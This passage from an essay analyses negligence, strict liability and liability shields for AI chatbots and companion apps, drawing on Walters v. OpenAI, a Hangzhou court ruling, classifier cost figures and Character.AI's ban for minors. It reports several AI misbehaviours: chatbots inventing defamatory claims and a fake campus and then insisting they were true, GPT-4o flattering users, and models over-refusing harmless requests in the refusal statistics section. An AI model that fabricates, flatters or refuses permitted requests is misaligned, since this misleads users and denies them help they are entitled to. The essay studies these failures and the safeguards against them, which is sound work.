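*Walters v. OpenAI* shows what can happen when a plaintiff doesn't identify a missing precaution. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in, but when he gave it a link to the complaint, it replied that it couldn't open documents online. After he tried again, it produced a false summary saying that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. Riehl knew the real lawsuit and worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was invented.

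Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't read the link and that its knowledge ended before the lawsuit began, and OpenAI's terms warned of errors.
- Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut this.
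- Walters admitted that the false statement had done him no harm.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make things up. Judge Cason replied that this would make the developer of a large language model liable for its mistakes, however careful the developer was. "That is not a negligence standard", she wrote, as quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog. Her reasoning fits Hand's formula, because the only precaution Walters proposed was to keep ChatGPT off the market, which would have deprived users of all its benefits.

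According to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025), a law clinic at New York University had urged the judge to ask whether OpenAI could have used an alternative design that would have prevented the false statement. That question is more useful, and it might have been harder for OpenAI to answer, because a system that has just told a user it can't open a document could be designed to refuse to summarise it, with very little loss to anyone.

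AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) argues that the ruling encourages companies both to warn users and to reduce errors. The incentive to warn is clearer, because a disclaimer is much cheaper than research. Goldman argues that if disclaimers are enough to avoid liability, hardly anyone will be able to sue over a chatbot's false statements. He also worries that OpenAI, as the dominant company, effectively sets the industry standard that courts will judge it by.

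Hand had dealt with that problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but he held the owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. OpenAI's lead over its competitors is good evidence of care, but it may not be a complete defence if a plaintiff can identify a practical safeguard that the whole industry neglected.

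Disclaimers would also help Bram's operator less. Riehl's doubts protected him, but a user who knows that Bram is invented can still follow Bram's advice. Other courts may not accept a disclaimer even for false statements. According to ASIS International, a German court held on 12 June 2026 that Google was responsible for false claims in its AI search summaries, even though it advised users to check them. Google said it would appeal.

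The Hangzhou Internet Court in China also rejected liability without fault. In June 2025, a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted that the campus was real, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and later suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates the judgment to December 2025.

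The court treated the chatbot as a service and required Liang to prove fault. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026) gives the court's four reasons: a general chatbot has no single purpose against which to test its quality, its answers aren't usually very dangerous, the company can't adequately foresee or control them, and strict liability might hold back the industry. One of the court's judges commented that strict liability this early could have a "chilling effect".

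The company still had to screen strictly for illegal content, warn users prominently about errors, and use the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy. It had displayed warnings on its welcome page and in the chat interface, and its system looked up documents before answering. The court found these measures reasonable. It also found no evidence that Liang had lost anything or that the invented campus had affected his choice of university.

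The ruling gives Bram's operator little reassurance because, according to CTILS, the court said that services for psychological counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements and give users special protection. The court didn't have to decide what those requirements and protections were. Neither Liang nor Walters had suffered a loss, so neither court had to weigh a safeguard against a serious injury.

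### What over-refusal costs

The most common drawback of a guardrail is over-refusal, when the system declines a harmless request. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused benign requests and how often they gave harmful answers to toxic ones. Two other language models judged the replies. The table shows results for five of the models on a prompt set that includes many harmless requests worded to look risky.

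| Model | Benign requests refused | Toxic requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the rate of answering toxic ones harmfully. Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still answered more than one in ten toxic ones harmfully, while Qwen did well on both. A company therefore can't assume that a model that refuses more is safer, and it can't easily argue that a safer model would have to be much less useful. A plaintiff could offer a model like Qwen as evidence of a reasonable alternative design, though it would need testing as a companion first. The models in the study are also fairly old and mostly small, and the two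 judges often disagreed about which replies were harmful.

An average refusal rate can hide which groups the refusals affect most. One Llama model refused 16% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Another refused to respond to a user who had written only that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, apparently reacting to the subject rather than to what the user meant.

Refusals are less common in everyday use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that, of 100,000 English prompts people had sent to chatbots, Beam refused 2.3%, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%, and some of these refusals may have been warranted. The rates can be far higher on sensitive subjects. On the benign biology questions in *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%, although there were only 12 such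 questions, each asked five times.

A companion app's detector for suicidal users would rarely interrupt people discussing recipes, but it might often interrupt sad conversations with people who are grieving, writing a tragic story or describing a bad day. Those users may value a companion most. An operator could report a 1% error rate across all conversations and still be interrupting a large share of these users' conversations.

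### How quickly a safeguard can become cheap

Anthropic has published unusually clear figures on the drawbacks of a safety filter. Its constitutional classifiers check requests and replies for dangerous content, mainly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The company wrote a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content, used a model to generate examples of both, and trained the classifiers on them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to defeat it, but refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing to be practical.

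An improved version cut the success rate of simulated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, though the rise in refusals wasn't statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from the following year, describes a system that adds only about 1% to computing costs. A first check that takes little computation screens every conversation using signals the model already produces internally. Only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier, which reads the user's message and the reply together. The first check can be oversensitive without annoying users, because its flags lead to the second check rather than a refusal. In a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

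These savings greatly change the result of Hand's formula. Character.AI spent about $120 million on computing in 2025. If similar classifiers for crisis conversations had raised that by 23.7%, they would have cost about $28 million a year and would have needed to prevent three $10 million injuries a year to justify the expense. At 1%, they would have cost $1.2 million a year, and preventing one such injury every eight years would have been enough. So a court could reasonably excuse a company for omitting the safeguard one year and find it negligent for the same omission the next.

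However, the comparison makes safeguards for companions look easier than they are. A crisis classifier would probably make more mistakes than a weapons classifier, because a reply that deepens someone's despair is harder to define than a request for weapons instructions. The low-compute first check also requires access to the model's internals, so an operator that rents its model would have to ask the supplier to provide that check.

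### The GPT-4o update

A precaution against OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o would have required very little sacrifice. In May 2025, soon after withdrawing the update, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

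Another week of testing would have delayed an update that few users were waiting for. OpenAI had to weigh that small burden against a risk to hundreds of millions of users, which its testers had noticed but nobody had measured. Even a low probability of serious harm to each user would have justified the delay. The company has since said it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a launch.

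The update also shows why users' approval is a poor measure of their benefit. Users rate a flattering model highly because it flatters them, so the trial counted part of the defect as an advantage. But people's attachment to a warm model still has some value. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. A fair calculation would have to include the loss to those users, even if some of them were better off without GPT-4o.

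### Character.AI's ban for minors

Character.AI took a much more drastic measure in October 2025, when it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then, according to Fortune (2025), they could chat for two hours a day, and that limit would shrink over the following weeks. The company also introduced a system for estimating users' ages and promised teenagers other ways to use the characters, such as making videos and stories.

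The public figures don't isolate the ban's effect on use or revenue. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month over 13 months. But Character.ai introduced advertising inside the app only in mid-2025 and added in-app purchases in early 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, so revenue might have grown faster without the ban.

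It is still possible to estimate a rough upper limit on the lost revenue. Accounts registered to minors made up about a tenth of the company's American accounts. The company's revenue in its best month was $5.3 million. If minors had brought in a tenth of that, losing all of them would have cost about $6.4 million a year, which is less than the value of one serious injury in the worked example. If minors used the app heavily enough to bring in 30%, the loss would be about $19 million a year, or about the value of two serious injuries. On these figures, the ban cost little compared with the company's losses of $8 million to $9 million a month.

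Revenue doesn't measure what teenagers lost when they were banned from the chatbots. Jones reports their reaction in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. The site had about 184 million visits a month at the time. Most users had probably come to no harm, and some may have been helped by a story or a sympathetic listener. The ban's benefits are also uncertain, because teenagers could evade it or move to other apps. A reasonable company would at least compare a ban with milder measures, such as crisis protection for everyone and no romantic characters for minors, which might prevent much of the harm while taking less away from teenagers.

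### Whether liability slows innovation

The Hangzhou court's worry about innovation is common, but the court cited no measurements to support it. The best evidence comes from other industries, and medical implants are the closest parallel. In the 1980s, a small Texas company called Vitek made jaw implants with Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. Many of the implants broke down and injured patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and the patients sued DuPont, which had supplied only a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

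Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo's *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) compares patents for the affected implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the suppliers withdrew. Patenting of implants fell substantially, but the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly. In 1998 Congress protected companies that only supply raw materials for implants.

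A companion app could easily be in Vitek's position, with a general model supplier in DuPont's. Goldman feared that the component ruling in *Garcia* would make model suppliers withdraw in the same way, and the revenue from a small companion app would hardly be enough to keep them. The parallel isn't exact, because a model produces every word that Bram says, while Teflon doesn't determine how an implant behaves. A model supplier therefore often has a better chance of preventing the harm than DuPont had. The study also can't establish that patients were worse off, because patent counts include bad inventions.

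Other studies point the other way. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), by Galasso and Luo, found that American states produced fewer medical device patents after limiting doctors' liability for malpractice. This is likely because doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for safer equipment. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, found that low or moderate liability costs tended to increase manufacturers' product research, while very high costs reduced it.

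Whether liability slows innovation therefore depends on how large and predictable it is, and on who bears it. Moderate liability for the company that controls the conversation would probably encourage better detectors and safer models. Large, unpredictable liability for suppliers with little control over the final product is the greater danger to innovation. Character.AI's bankruptcy isn't good evidence that lawsuits kill useful products, because the company said its business would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

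Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to hold back innovation by freezing early designs and protecting large companies, which help to write the rules. He would keep liability, because he thinks general principles of injury law, which courts develop case by case, can already deal with AI. His objection applies more to detailed rules for AI companions than to a negligence suit against Bram's operator.

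### Negligence, strict liability and a shield

Some companies and legislators favour a liability shield, which would protect a company from certain lawsuits if an independent auditor certified that it used approved safeguards. An early version of California's SB 813 (2025) would have given certified AI developers a defence in personal injury cases. A shield would appeal to Bram's operator because the company would know what to install before anyone was hurt.

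The rules differ most clearly when a new safeguard appears. Suppose the operator already has the crisis detector, and four injuries a year still occur. Someone then invents a better detector that would prevent three of them for $5 million a year.

| Rule | Who pays for the four injuries | Incentive to install the better detector |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The victims | Strong once a reasonable company would know about it |
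| Strict liability | The operator, where there is a defect | Strong as soon as it would reduce damages |
| Shield for audited compliance | The victims | Weak until the auditor requires it |

Negligence has the advantage that the standard of care rises as safeguards improve, but a court can hold a company only to precautions that somebody can identify. A victim can hardly blame the operator for failing to invent a better detector. Strict liability gives the operator a reason to invent one, since each injury the detector prevents saves the operator up to $10 million. The operator also usually knows more than any plaintiff about which safeguards would work, and strict liability gives it a reason to use that knowledge.

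The strongest objection to strict liability is that a company pays for the harm it causes but isn't compensated for the people it helps. The maker of the earlier hypothetical chatbot, which prevents 30 suicides and causes 20, could owe $200 million for the deaths and receive nothing for the lives saved. It might close the service or exclude everyone who seems unhappy. Under negligence, it could continue if it took every precaution worth its cost. Strict liability is also much less effective when a company can't afford the damages, because a company that expects to go bankrupt has less reason to prevent large losses.

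A shield from liability works best when the auditor can test for the danger and the product stays the same. American medical devices come closest to this. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk device blocks most state-law claims over its design. The maker of an approved device generally needs permission for changes that affect safety, but a chatbot company can replace the model behind every character overnight. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on OpenAI's self-harm tests than the model before it, so a certificate for the older model would have been misleading about the newer one.

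A legislature could reduce these problems by making the certificate expire whenever the model changes substantially, and by withdrawing protection from a company that knows of a danger the audit missed. It could also treat the certificate as rebuttable evidence of reasonable care, which would preserve some incentive to do better than the auditor requires. Even then, large companies would have the most influence over the approved list and could most easily pay for audits.

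None of this would compensate the four remaining victims. The American vaccine injury programme is a possible model. After lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the American market, Congress limited vaccine makers' liability in 1986 and created a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, that lets injured people claim compensation without proving fault. A similar fund could cover the $40 million of harm in the example by collecting $2 a year from each of 20 million users. But the vaccine programme relies on a table of recognised injuries and the period after vaccination in which each must appear. Nobody yet knows enough about the harms chatbots cause to write such a table for conversations like those with Bram.
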